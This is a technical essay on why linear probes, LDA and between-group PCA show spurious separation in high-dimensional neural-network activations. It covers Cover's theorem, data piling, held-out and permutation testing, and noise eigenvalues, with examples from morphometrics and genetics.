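The separable fraction, $A(n,d)/2^n$, equals the probability that $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin give at most $d$ heads. It is therefore 1 for up to $d+1$ points and one half at $2(d+1)$ points. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate every labelling of up to 4,097 points. The fraction is still 98.5 per cent at 8,000 points, but it is one half at 8,194 and 1.2 per cent at 8,400.

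The 400 true and false statements in the earlier example are far below these limits, so a hyperplane can perfectly fit any of their $2^{400}$ possible labellings. Perfect separation of the points used for fitting is therefore no evidence that the network represents truth.

A perfect fit also doesn't determine how to classify the next statement. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) calls a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both fit all the old labels put it in different classes. When there are no more old points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. With random labels in 4,096 dimensions, Cover's formula implies that 98 per cent of new points are ambiguous after 8,192 examples and about a third after 16,384.

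The post *curse of dimensionality*, on the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, objects that this theory treats all labellings as equally probable, which real labels are not. That is a good reason not to use the count to predict how a classifier will do on real labels, but a null baseline needs exactly this assumption. The count can also support a result. If a hyperplane separated 20,000 statements in 4,096 dimensions without error, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

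*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when the points are not in general position. If all the activations lay exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace, the number of points at which half the labellings are separable would fall to 102. Lying close to the subspace would not be enough to lower it, because the count ignores how far apart the classes are, and a hyperplane can use arbitrarily small deviations from the subspace.

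### Data piling

When there are more dimensions than points, LDA can separate two classes and also project all the points in each class onto a single value, which statisticians call data piling. This happens along any direction $w$ with $w^\top x_i=1$ for every point in one class and $w^\top x_i=-1$ for every point in the other. These conditions give $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns, which have a solution whenever the points are linearly independent.

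Ahn and Marron (2010), in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, point out that infinitely many piling directions exist in the subspace the data span. They study the one that puts the two piles furthest apart. In a dissertation, Ahn (2006), in *High Dimension, Low Sample Size Data Analysis*, gives its formula,

$$w\propto S_T^{+}(\mu_1-\mu_2),$$

where $S_T^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the total scatter, which inverts the matrix only along directions where the data vary. When $d\le n-2$, this is exactly the LDA direction. Maximal piling is thus a natural continuation of LDA into spaces where the ordinary formula breaks down.

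The gap between the piles can be large even for noise. If every coordinate is an independent Gaussian with variance 1 and the labels split the points in half at random, the squared gap is about $4(d-n+2)/n$. For $n = 400$ points in $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions, the gap is about 6.1. A histogram of the fitted points would show two spikes that far apart, while new points from the same source, projected onto the same direction, would form a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, whatever their labels.

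Ahn illustrated piling with 60 points in 4,000 dimensions, from two classes that did differ. Their means were $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ on every axis, or 12.6 apart. The projection showed two perfect piles. By the formula above, noise alone would have put the piles about 16 apart, and the real difference raises the gap only to about 20. A reader who saw only the plot could not tell whether the classes really differed.

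A direction that piles the data can still be useful. In Ahn's simulations with classes that really differed, the piling direction classified new points much better in very high dimensions than Fisher's formula with a pseudo-inverse of the within-class covariance. Other classifiers also pile the data, but less. With 40 points in 50 dimensions, Ahn found moderate piling along the direction of a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two classes. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, prove relationships between support vector machines and both the mean-difference and the maximal piling directions.

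### Three clusters from a single cloud

Between-group PCA runs PCA on the class means and then projects all the individual points onto the resulting axes. It seems safer than LDA because it doesn't invert a covariance matrix. Biologists who study the shapes of bones and faces adopted it for data with more measurements than specimens, where LDA fails. In 2011 the statistician Fred Bookstein co-wrote a paper recommending it for such data, but he withdrew the advice in *Pathologies of Between-Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics* (2019).

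Bookstein simulated 30 specimens with 300 measurements each, all drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and split the specimens arbitrarily into three groups of ten. Between-group PCA nevertheless showed three tight, well-separated clusters at the corners of a nearly equilateral triangle. A dozen repetitions with new random numbers gave the same triangle, only rotated or reflected. Four groups of ten with 400 measurements per specimen gave a tetrahedron.

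Let each of $C$ groups contain $m$ points, so that $n=Cm$. With $m=10$, each group mean has a variance of $1/10$ on every axis. Over 300 axes, this gives an expected squared distance of $300/10=30$ from the true centre. The squared distance between two independent group means is about 60, which puts them about 7.7 units apart. Because it sums many independent terms, this squared distance varies little between pairs of groups, so the means form a nearly equilateral triangle.

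PCA of the three means measures their variance around their own average. The expected total is

$$\frac{C-1}{C}\cdot\frac{d}{m}=\frac23\times 30=20,$$

and it lies entirely within $C-1=2$ dimensions. Each axis therefore has an eigenvalue of about

$$\frac{d}{Cm}=\frac dn=\frac{300}{30}=10.$$

In Bookstein's first example the two eigenvalues came to 11.3 and 10.1.

The spread inside each group stays small. The axes depend only on the group means, and in Gaussian data the deviations of points from their group mean are independent of those means. Each group's standard deviation along these axes is therefore about 1, as it would be along any axis chosen in advance, while the group centres lie 7.7 apart. The activation example has almost the same ratio of dimensions to points, since $4096/400$ is just over 10.

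Bookstein also kept the 30 points fixed and regrouped them. They can be divided into three groups of ten in about 925 billion ways, and every regrouping he tried gave the same triangle with different points at each corner. The axes changed almost completely each time. Finding the same picture again in a reshuffled or reduced sample is not evidence that the groups are real, because the method produces that picture from noise.

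Between-group PCA can add false structure even when the groups really differ. In another simulation, four groups differed by equal steps along one real factor, so their true means lay on a straight line. Between-group PCA recovered this factor as its first axis but added two fictitious axes, which made the groups appear to follow a curve through three dimensions. A researcher studying growth could easily mistake that curve for a biological finding.

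### The smallest group goes to the end of the axis

The expected squared distance of a group's mean from the true centre is $d/m$, where $d$ is the number of measurements and $m$ is the group's size, so the means of smaller groups tend to lie further out. Bookstein simulated groups of 40, 10, 7 and 3 specimens with 300 meaningless measurements. By this formula, their means lie about 2.7, 5.5, 6.5 and 10 units from the centre.

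Between-group PCA treats every mean as one point, however few specimens it represents, so the first axis tends to point toward the most distant mean. In the simulation, the first axis contrasted the group of 3 with the largest group, and the second contrasted the group of 7 with the largest group. When Bookstein enlarged the group of 3 to 10, the first axis shifted to the group of 7, which was now the smallest. A rare category in a set of labelled activations could likewise end up at the extreme of a map simply because it has few examples.

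In *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis*, Farnell (2022) fixed one group at 10 points and increased the other two to as many as 300 each, again with 300 independent variables. Weighting each mean by its group size corrected the distorted eigenvalues, but the group of 10 still appeared separate from the rest.

### How much separation the plot adds

In the companion paper *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019) kept three groups of 40 and increased the number of measurements from 12 to 120 and then to 360. The groups overlapped less with each increase. Their explanation is that the projection keeps all the variance between the group means, real or accidental, but only about $(C-1)/d$ of the variance within groups.

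For independent variables with equal variances, this gives the share of variance in the plot that lies between the groups:

$$\frac{d}{d+C(m-1)}.$$

With 80 variables and three random groups of ten, the formula predicts that differences between groups will account for 74.8 per cent of the scatter in the projection, and the average over 10,000 simulations was 74.7 per cent. In the full space, these differences account for only $2/29$ of the scatter on average, or 6.9 per cent, so the projection makes a chance difference look more than ten times as large. In Bookstein's example, the share is 92 per cent in the plot and the same 6.9 per cent in the full space. Reports of how strongly labels dominate a latent space should therefore give the share computed before projection.

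Between-group PCA produces the most false separation when variables are independent. Cardini and colleagues repeated the experiments with Gaussian data that had the covariances of real bone measurements but no group differences. False separation was weaker, though it still grew with the number of variables. Data modelled on marmot jaws, where ten principal components hold 90 per cent of the variance, showed less of it than data modelled on vervet monkey skulls, where 56 components are needed to reach that share.

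### Why avoiding the inverse is not enough

With two classes, between-group PCA has a single axis, the mean-difference direction. Partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), a method common in chemistry and genetics, finds the direction with the greatest covariance between data and labels. With two classes, its first component is also the mean-difference direction, so results about one method apply to the other.

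None of them uses the within-class covariance, so none can exploit a direction merely because its within-class scatter is zero. They still use the labels to choose a direction, however, and the sample means always differ by chance. Suppose two random classes contain $n/2$ points each and every coordinate is independent noise with variance 1. The squared gap between the sample means is about $4d/n$, and the within-class variance along the line joining them is 1. For LDA the inverse enlarges the squared gap, measured in within-class variances, to about $4d/(n-d)$. In large samples, this gives the following accuracies on the fitting data:

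| Points per dimension | Mean difference | LDA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 63% |
| 5 | 67% | 69% |
| 2 | 76% | 84% |
| 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 100% |

With plenty of points, the two methods overfit almost equally. LDA gets much worse as $n$ approaches $d$, because the covariance matrix it inverts becomes nearly singular. The mean-difference direction gets worse more gradually, but at ten dimensions per point it appears to separate the groups just as well. The table also suggests that Farnell's rule of thumb, at least as many points in each group as there are variables, is too lenient when accuracy is measured on the fitting data. With two groups, the rule allows as few as two points per dimension, and at that ratio random labels give 76 per cent accuracy.

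Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, tested this directly. They drew points from a uniform distribution, labelled them at random and lowered the ratio of points to dimensions from 2:1 to 1:200. The two groups looked more and more separate in the plots. The error on points left out of the fit (cross-validation) stayed near one half. The middle column here comes from the formula $4d/n$:

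| Points to dimensions | Gap on fitting data, in within-class standard deviations | Error on left-out points |
|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 1.4 | 53% |
| 1:2 | 2.8 | 53% |
| 1:20 | 8.9 | 50% |
| 1:200 | 28 | 48% |

Ruiz-Perez and colleagues add that data sets with 50 samples and 50,000 genes, a ratio of 1:1,000, are common in biology.

Correlation between the dimensions changes this comparison in favour of the mean difference. Chance differences between means fall mostly along the directions of greatest variance, where the points within each class are also widely spread. For the mean-difference direction, one can allow for this by replacing $d$ with an effective number of dimensions,

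$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the within-class covariance. This equals $d$ when all the variances are equal and is smaller otherwise. If 400 activations in 4,096 dimensions had an effective dimension of 50, random labels would give the mean-difference direction about 64 per cent on the fitting data instead of 99.9. LDA, which is unaffected by rescaling, would still reach 100 per cent.

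### One group of women, split at random

Mitteroecker and Schaefer (2022), in *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics*, show the same contrast on real data. They used facial scans of 100 male and 100 female British adolescents, each described by 250 three-dimensional points (750 coordinates). They put the first 50 females in one group, the other 50 in a second and the males in a third. The two female groups should differ only by chance.

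On the first two principal components, the female groups overlapped completely, and a classifier assigned females to the correct group 50 per cent of the time. Between-group PCA on all the coordinates separated the groups slightly. The effect was so small because facial coordinates are strongly correlated. With ten effective dimensions, two random groups of 50 would differ by only about 0.6 standard deviations. The difference shrank further when Mitteroecker and Schaefer kept just the first four principal components before applying between-group PCA.

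They then applied LDA for three groups, which biologists call canonical variate analysis. On the first four principal components, it gave about the same overlap as between-group PCA. On the first 100, it separated males from females completely and pushed the two female groups far apart. With 200 faces and only 100 dimensions, the within-class covariance was still invertible. LDA can therefore give badly misleading results with far fewer dimensions than it takes to make that covariance singular. By Cover's count, a hyperplane in 100 dimensions can perfectly separate any split of 100 women in general position.

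The authors could draw the facial features that corresponded to these axes, but they describe these features as noise that happened to separate the groups and would not help classify new faces. PCA did not create this division, but with two components it understated the real difference between males and females. Mitteroecker and Schaefer advise having at least five to ten times as many cases as variables before using LDA.

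## What held-out testing repairs and what it leaves

Held-out testing removes the false separation that a projection shows with random labels, provided that the test points are not used to fit the projection. That condition is easy to break without noticing. Held-out accuracy can also understate real separation, because LDA with few training points per dimension can score near chance on classes that are far apart.

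### Why unseen points return to chance

Suppose coin tosses assign the points to two classes of equal size. Fitting a projection on one set of points yields a direction $w$ that depends on those points and their labels. A new point $x$ comes from the same distribution whichever label it gets, and neither the point nor its label influenced $w$. The projected value $w^\top x$ therefore has the same distribution in both classes, so any threshold classifies half the new points correctly on average, even if $w$ separates the fitting points perfectly.

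Suppose a data set has 200 points in 1,000 dimensions, where every coordinate is independent noise with variance 1, and a random half of the points are labelled "true". LDA in its data-piling form projects each class onto a single value, and the two values lie about 4 apart. If a researcher fits this projection on all 200 points, then sets 40 aside and learns a threshold from the other 160, the threshold classifies all 40 correctly. With the mean-difference direction instead, the accuracy is about 99 per cent.

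The correct order is to split the data before fitting the projection, which may mean moving only one line of code. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the points into five groups of 40 and, for each group, fits both the projection and the threshold on the other 160. The average accuracy is then about 50 per cent, and with 200 classifications, chance moves it between roughly 43 and 57 per cent.

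Using the class labels to choose dimensions leaks information in the same way. Suppose an analyst uses all 200 random points to find the 10 dimensions on which the classes differ most, discards the other 990 dimensions, and then splits the points into 160 for training and 40 for testing. A mean-difference classifier fitted on the training points classifies about 70 per cent of the test points correctly. Every step after the selection is sound, so a reader who sees only the final analysis cannot spot the problem.

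Steps that ignore the labels are much less dangerous. Centring the data or running PCA on all 200 points can't lift accuracy on random labels above chance, because the labels remain unrelated to the projected points. With real classes, these steps can still shift the estimate slightly, so it is better to fit them on the training points only.

### Stable pictures and omitted points

Biologists have argued over whether resampling can make between-group PCA reliable, since the method turns a single random cloud into well-separated clusters. Bookstein, who demonstrated the problem, thinks resampling can't. He left out each of his 30 simulated specimens in turn, repeated the analysis and rotated each result to match the original. The three false clusters hardly moved. Their coordinates had standard errors of 0.04 to 0.18, while the clusters were nearly 8 units apart. The clusters also kept their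 triangular arrangement when he deleted a large part of the sample at random. He concluded that in such data researchers should use permutation tests only to support a hypothesis and never to reject one.

Cardini and Polly (2020), in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They simulated three groups of 40 specimens with up to 720 measurements, repeating each setting 100 times. For each specimen, they computed the between-group axes from the other 119 and projected the omitted specimen onto them. When the groups were random, they overlapped in a plot of these scores even with 720 measurements, whereas the ordinary plot separated them completely.

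They also ran a permutation test for differences between the group means, which should give a false alarm in about 5 per cent of random data sets:

| Data given to the test | False alarms |
|---|---|
| All the original measurements | About 5% |
| Ordinary between-group scores, 4 measurements | 25–30% |
| Ordinary between-group scores, 60 or more measurements | Nearly 100% |
| Cross-validated scores | About 15–25% |

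Testing the cross-validated scores for group differences still gives too many false positives, probably because the test shuffled the labels after the original labels had already helped produce the scores. Cardini and Polly ran the test on these scores only to measure the distortion, and they recommend testing the original measurements. Cross-validation also did not restore the groups' true positions. When the true means were evenly spaced along a line, the plotted means still bent away from it, though less than in the ordinary plot. In *Overcoming the Spurious Groups Problem in Between-Group PCA* (2021), Thioulouse and colleagues describe software that combines a significance test for the groups with a cross-validated projection.

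Both sides are right about what they tested. Bookstein tested whether the plot changes when one specimen is left out. It doesn't, because the other 29 stay the same and the method makes a triangle out of any such data. Cardini and Polly tested where a specimen lands when it did not influence the axes. Bookstein notes in a footnote that the usual leave-one-out test classifies the omitted specimen, while his own examines the axes.

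He cared about the axes because biologists interpret them. Anyone who calls $w$ "the truth direction" has the same reason to care, because a direction can classify new points well without being reproducible. Suppose two classes of statements form spherical clouds in 4,096 dimensions, with means 4 standard deviations apart, and two teams each fit a mean-difference direction to their own 200 statements. Each direction classifies about 79 per cent of new statements correctly, but the two directions are 81 degrees apart, and each is 66 degrees from the true one. With random labels, the angle between them would be within a degree or two of 90. Comparing directions fitted to separate halves of the data therefore tests stability, but leaving out one point at a time does not.

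### How held-out accuracy can understate a difference

When the classes do differ, LDA must estimate their means and covariance, and errors in either estimate lower its accuracy on new points. *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (Wang and Jiang, 2017) separates the two effects for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. Let $y=d/n$ be the number of dimensions per training point, with half the points in each class.

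Suppose first that we know the covariance and can whiten the data exactly. The true mean difference then has length $\Delta$. Each coordinate of the estimated difference has an error variance of $4/n$, and over $d$ coordinates these errors add $4y$ to its squared length. They point in random directions and contribute nothing useful, so the gap between the classes along the estimated direction is only

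$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{\Delta^2+4y}}=\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1+4y/\Delta^2}} .$$

Estimating the covariance costs more. Its inverse gives too much weight to directions whose variance the sample happened to underestimate. On average this multiplies the projected gap by $1/(1-y)$ but the projected standard deviation by $1/(1-y)^{3/2}$, which leaves a net factor of $\sqrt{1-y}$. For $y<1$, held-out accuracy is therefore approximately

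$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-y}}{\sqrt{1+4y/\Delta^2}}\right).$$

*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) credits this error rate to Deev (1970) and Raudys (1972), part of a large Soviet literature on classification in many dimensions.

For $\Delta=2$ the best possible accuracy is 84 per cent. The formula gives 82 per cent at $y=0.1$, 72 per cent at $y=0.5$ and 59 per cent at $y=0.9$. In 4,096 dimensions, even $y=0.9$ means about 4,550 training statements. Guessing could also produce 59 per cent on 100 test statements, so a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network does not represent the property.

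Unequal class sizes bias the threshold in favour of the larger class, because the estimated mean of the smaller class is noisier. With $\Delta=2$, 100 dimensions and training classes of 400 and 100, Wang and Jiang's formula gives 82 per cent accuracy on the larger class and 74 per cent on the smaller, although the two clouds have the same shape. Correcting the threshold brings both to about 78 per cent. The bias does not affect the AUROC, which does not use a threshold.

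With far more dimensions than points, researchers often run LDA with a pseudo-inverse. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher’s linear discriminant function, ‘naive Bayes’, and some alternatives*, proved that the worst-case error of this version of LDA tends to one half as $d/n$ grows without limit. They compared it with the independence rule (also called naive Bayes), which scales each axis by its own variance and ignores all correlations. Its worst-case accuracy approaches

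$$\Phi\!\left(\Delta\,\frac{\sqrt{K}}{1+K}\right),$$

where $K$ is the largest possible ratio between the biggest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. For $\Delta=2$ this gives 84 per cent at $K=1$, 72 per cent at $K=10$ and 64 per cent at $K=30$, roughly the value they estimate for a set of leukaemia gene measurements. These are lower limits, and they expect the rule to do better in practice.

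The guarantee depends on Bickel and Levina's assumption that the coordinates of the class means decay quickly, so that one can estimate them well by shrinking the later ones towards zero. Wang and Jiang make no such assumption, and in their model accuracy falls to 50 per cent as $d/n$ grows, even if the covariance is known. The guarantee also fails when all axes share a common correlation, because $K$ then grows with the number of dimensions.

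### Shrinkage, and PCA before LDA

Shrinking the estimated covariance towards the identity matrix can recover part of the accuracy lost in estimating it. If the true within-class covariance is the identity and we add $\kappa I$ to the estimate, Wang and Jiang's result for classes of equal size becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta/2}{\sqrt{1+4y/\Delta^2}}\sqrt{\frac{2r}{r+1+y+\kappa}}\right),\qquad r=\sqrt{(1+y+\kappa)^2-4y}.$$

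This also works for $y>1$. With $\Delta=2$ it gives the following held-out accuracies, where an equal blend means $\kappa=1$:

| Dimensions per training point | LDA, almost no shrinkage | LDA, equal blend with the identity | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 78% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 75% | 77% |
| 2 | 66% | 70% | 72% |
| 10 | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Accuracy in the first column falls to 50 per cent when there is exactly one dimension per point, and then recovers. In 1,000 dimensions, LDA with almost no shrinkage therefore does better with 500 training points than with 1,111. A researcher who collects more data and sees accuracy drop may have run into this effect. Even moderate shrinkage removes most of the effect.

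The mean difference does best in every row because the clouds in this model are spherical, so there are no correlations for LDA to exploit. LDA does better in the earlier two-axis example, where the classes differ only on the low-variance axis. With 100 training points, the estimated difference on the high-variance axis has a standard error of 2, as large as the real difference on the other axis. An error of that size turns the mean-difference direction by 45 degrees and lowers its accuracy to 54 per cent. LDA, with only two dimensions to handle, reaches about 97.6 per cent. Heavy shrinkage would lose most of that advantage. The best amount of shrinkage depends on the data, so researchers should choose it by cross-validation inside the training set.

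Sparse versions of LDA assume instead that only $s$ of the $d$ weights in the best direction are nonzero. Wang and Jiang cite a result in which the relative excess error grows with $s\sqrt{\log d/n}$, so even thousands of dimensions add little error if $s$ is small. This assumption may or may not hold for a given network's activations, since a property could be spread over many coordinates.

Another option is to run PCA first and then LDA on what remains. Chen and Tang (2021), in *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure*, prove that a method of this kind approaches the best possible accuracy. They assume that a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, which are all equal, and that after whitening the classes differ on only a few coordinates. Their method uses the leading components to estimate the whitening matrix and keeps the remaining directions,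 giving them a common scale. The proof therefore does not support the more common practice of keeping only the first $k$ components, which can discard the class difference.

Truntzer, Mercier and colleagues (2007), in *Importance of data structure in comparing two dimension reduction methods for classification*, compared PCA followed by LDA with between-group analysis, which here amounts to the mean-difference direction. They simulated two elongated clouds and varied the angle between the class difference and the long axis. When the class difference lay along the long axis, PCA with LDA scored 69 per cent and the mean difference 67. When the angle was 60 degrees, they scored 91 and 79 per cent. The team chose the number of components that gave the lowest error over fifty test splits and reported the error from those same splits, which slightly inflates the score for PCA with LDA. This bias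 could explain the 2-point gap but hardly the 12-point gap.

### Permutation tests and the uncertainty of an accuracy

A permutation test measures how well a whole procedure scores when the labels are unrelated to the data. The analyst shuffles the labels, repeats every step that used them (including any choice of layer, dimensions or shrinkage) and records the score. If $b$ of $N$ shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is $(b+1)/(N+1)$, so with 999 shuffles it can't be lower than 0.001.

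Used this way, the test handles Bookstein's example correctly, giving a large p-value because every regrouping produces the same triangle. The test goes wrong if the analyst fits the projection once and shuffles the labels afterwards. LDA has a different problem when there are more dimensions than points. Its accuracy on the fitting data is 100 per cent for the real labels and for every shuffle, so the test needs a held-out score to detect a real difference.

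Repeating the whole procedure on shuffled labels also accounts for biases in cross-validation. Suppose a classifier has learned nothing and always guesses the majority class in its training data. With 100 points in each of two classes, leaving one point out makes the other class the majority, so every guess is wrong and accuracy is zero. The classifier would also score zero on shuffled labels, so the comparison would stay fair.

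In genetics, *Population structure and genetic diversity of invasive Fall Armyworm after 2 years* includes a simple check of this kind. The researchers ran LDA on eight principal components for insects from four regions, then randomised the groups and ran it again. This is good practice, but measuring how much the separation varies by chance requires many shuffles.

A small p-value shows only that the labels and activations are related. The size of the effect needs its own error bar. For an accuracy $a$ on $m$ independent test points, the standard error is

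$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}} .$$

An accuracy of 90 per cent on 100 statements has a standard error of 3 percentage points and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 84 to 96 per cent. A test needs about 240 examples to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing an accuracy of 59 per cent from 50 per cent.

Repeated splits don't add test points. One of the data sets Truntzer and colleagues used has 58 lymphoma patients. Fifty random splits produce about 950 test classifications, but they all come from the same 58 people. With 58 people, an accuracy of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The spread across the splits shows how much the result depends on the choice of split, but it is a poor guide to how accurate the classifier would be on another 58 patients.

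### Errors that a random split leaves in place

A random split copies any confound into both halves. In the earlier example, where the true statements are shorter than the false ones, a probe that has learned only sentence length does as well on the held-out statements as on the training ones. The researcher has to break the link between length and truth, for instance by matching the lengths or by testing on a set where the true statements are longer. With speech, one can hold out every recording from some speakers, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising a voice.

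Related items on both sides of the split can produce high accuracy from meaningless labels. Suppose there are 400 training statements with random labels. Each test statement is a paraphrase of one of them, has the same label, and has activations that correlate with its partner's at $\rho=0.5$. The fitted mean difference contains a small piece of every training point, so it leans towards the correct answer for each paraphrase. For spherical data its accuracy on the test statements is

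$$\Phi\!\left(\rho\sqrt{d/n}\right),$$

which in 4,096 dimensions comes to 95 per cent. Correlated activations weaken the effect: with an effective dimension of 50, the figure is 57 per cent. Pairs of nearly identical statements with opposite labels do the reverse and can push accuracy below 50 per cent. The solution in both cases is to keep all the versions of a statement on the same side of the split. A permutation test must likewise preserve the way labels are shared within each family of statements.

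Reporting the best of many layers can greatly inflate accuracy. A probe on one uninformative layer has about a 3 per cent chance of scoring 60 per cent or more on 100 test statements. If 32 such layers gave independent results, the chance that at least one would score that high would be about 60 per cent, though the true figure is lower because neighbouring layers are similar. An ordinary split into training and test sets doesn't prevent this inflation, because the test set is used to choose the layer. Splitting the data three ways does prevent it, with one part used to fit the probes, another to select the layer, and the last to measure the accuracy to report.

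### Labels that come from the same space

The problem is hardest to notice when the labels come from clustering the activations. If a plane through the centre cuts a single spherical Gaussian cloud in 10 dimensions in half, much as k-means with two clusters would, LDA fitted on 1,000 of the points classifies about 98 per cent of new points correctly, even though the cloud has no groups and no gap. The label depends only on which side of the plane a point lies, and LDA has learned the plane's position.

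An analyst can split the data first, cluster only the training points, label each test point by its nearest cluster centre, and still get a very high score. A permutation test does not help either, because accuracy is 50 per cent with shuffled labels and much higher with the cluster labels. The same thing happens if someone clusters a model's activations, gives the clusters names such as "sycophantic" and "frank", and trains a probe to predict those names.

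Population geneticists routinely use this procedure. Jombart and colleagues introduced it in *Discriminant analysis of principal components* (2010), where k-means finds groups in genetic data and LDA on the principal components then displays them. They tested the assignments externally by comparing them with the populations they had simulated, but users with real samples usually don't know the true populations.

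Miller, Cullingham and Peery (2020), in *The influence of a priori grouping on inference of genetic clusters*, simulated pairs of populations with varying rates of migration between them, sampled 10 individuals from each population, and ran the method both with the known groups and with groups from k-means. The method nearly always separated the known groups, even when migration had mixed the two populations completely. With 2,000 genetic markers, k-means found the correct two groups in every data set at the two lowest migration rates and in none at the three highest, where it always chose more than two. The researchers had automated the choice of the number of groups, and they note that the software was not designed to recognise a single population.

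One example from Miller and colleagues shows the circularity. In a simulated data set with weak but real differences between two populations, a plain PCA plot distinguished them. K-means split the same 20 individuals into ten groups, and the discriminant plot then displayed groups unrelated to the simulated populations. Miller and colleagues did not measure held-out accuracy, so the example concerns only the plot. They also reviewed 224 published analyses that used the method. Of these, 204 aimed to discover groups, and only 78 of the 224 reported how many principal components they had kept, a number that strongly affects how separate the groups look.

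*Genetic diversity and population structure of Passiflora spp. using inter-primer binding site* (2026), a study of passion fruit plants, shows how persuasive a discriminant plot can be. A map made without group labels put 28.55 per cent of the variation on its first two axes and showed no clearly defined groups among 88 plants. The researchers then used a discriminant method and reported a clearer and more robust pattern, with 61.2 per cent of the between-group variation on two axes. The two percentages have different denominators because the second excludes variation within groups. LDA should also give a clearer picture whether or not the groups are real.

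If the groups were found by clustering, a fair null baseline has to include the clustering step. The analyst simulates a single Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the data, clusters it with the same settings, runs the same projection and classifier, and repeats this many times. If the real data separate no better than these clouds, the clusters probably just divide up continuous variation. Labels from an independent source, such as a fact-checker's verdict on each statement, avoid this problem because they are not derived from the latent space.

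## What captured variance shows and misses

PCA has an advantage over every method that uses labels because it can't fit them. If true and false statements separate along the first principal component, that separation doesn't come from fitting the labels. In the facial scans described earlier, PCA left the two random halves of the female group overlapping while LDA pulled them apart.

The variance share is less trustworthy. Sampling noise, slow drift, a few extreme coordinates or a property nobody meant to study can make it large, and it can be tiny even for a property the network computes perfectly.

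### Separation without labels

Using the labels after PCA to pick the component that best separates the classes adds little false accuracy. With 100 randomly labelled points in 4,096 dimensions, a threshold in the middle of any one component gives 50 per cent accuracy, give or take 5 points. The best of the first ten components typically reaches about 59 per cent, whereas LDA would reach 100 per cent.

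*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) used PCA in this way on language models. The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and subtracted one activation from the other. They ran PCA on these differences and classified each question by whether its score on the first component was positive or negative. Accuracy was high, and competitive with asking the model directly. They used labels only to decide which sign meant "true".

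This is good evidence that truth can be prominent without any label fitting. However, subtracting one version from the other before PCA cancels most of what they share, such as topic and length. The result concerns the differences, and a variance share computed from them would not be a share of the variance in the whole latent space.

### Eigenvalues of pure noise

Bookstein, whose simulations showed that between-group PCA can produce false clusters, also ran ordinary PCA on noise. He drew 60 points with 600 independent variables, each with variance 1. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but the 59 non-zero eigenvalues ranged from 5.07 to 17.18.

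Sixty centred points span only 59 dimensions, and the total variance of about 600 has to fit into them, so the eigenvalues average just over 10. The Marchenko–Pastur theorem gives their spread. For independent variables with variance 1, nearly all the non-zero eigenvalues lie between

$$\left(\sqrt{d/n}-1\right)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\left(\sqrt{d/n}+1\right)^2 ,$$

which for $d/n=10$ means between 4.7 and 17.3.

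The first component in this example captures 2.9 per cent of the variance of the 60 points, but only 0.17 per cent of the variance of new points. Like accuracy, a variance share can be measured in-sample or on held-out data, but researchers rarely report the held-out figure. The gap between the two is small when a few directions dominate, because a direction with several hundred times the variance of the others has an in-sample share close to its true share. The gap is largest with few points. The first component of $n$ points always captures at least $1/(n-1)$ of their variance, so with nine points it captures at least 12.5 per cent whatever the data.

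Sampling noise can also hide real classes. For spherical clouds, the first component always finds the class difference when data are unlimited, but with $n$ points it carries information about the classes only if

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{4}>\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

where $\Delta$ is again the distance between the means in within-class standard deviations. (This is a large-sample result, so the boundary is less sharp in practice.) For 400 activations in 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is $\Delta\approx3.6$. At $\Delta=3.5$ the best possible accuracy is 96 per cent, and a mean-difference classifier fitted on the 400 points would classify about 80 per cent of new points correctly, but the first component would stay near 50.

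At $\Delta=4$, the first principal component classifies about 74 per cent of points correctly on both the fitting data and new data, because PCA does not use the labels. The component captures 0.43 per cent of the variance, the same share it would capture if the data contained no classes. A researcher could learn about the classes by colouring the points on this component by class, but not from its share of the variance.

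### Waves from smooth or drifting data

These calculations assume that the points are independent. Successive tokens in a text are not, and neither are snapshots of a network taken during training. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) examined an extreme case, a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Each step goes in a random direction, so the walk has no preferred direction and no rhythm. Yet after $t$ of $n$ steps, its position along the $k$th component closely follows

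$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right).$$

In PCA of a long random walk in many dimensions, the position on the first component moves from one end to the other, while the position on the second goes across and comes back. Plotted against each other, the two positions trace a smooth parabola. The first components also capture large shares of the variance. The share of the $k$th component approaches $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, which is 61 per cent for the first, 15 for the second and 7 for the third.

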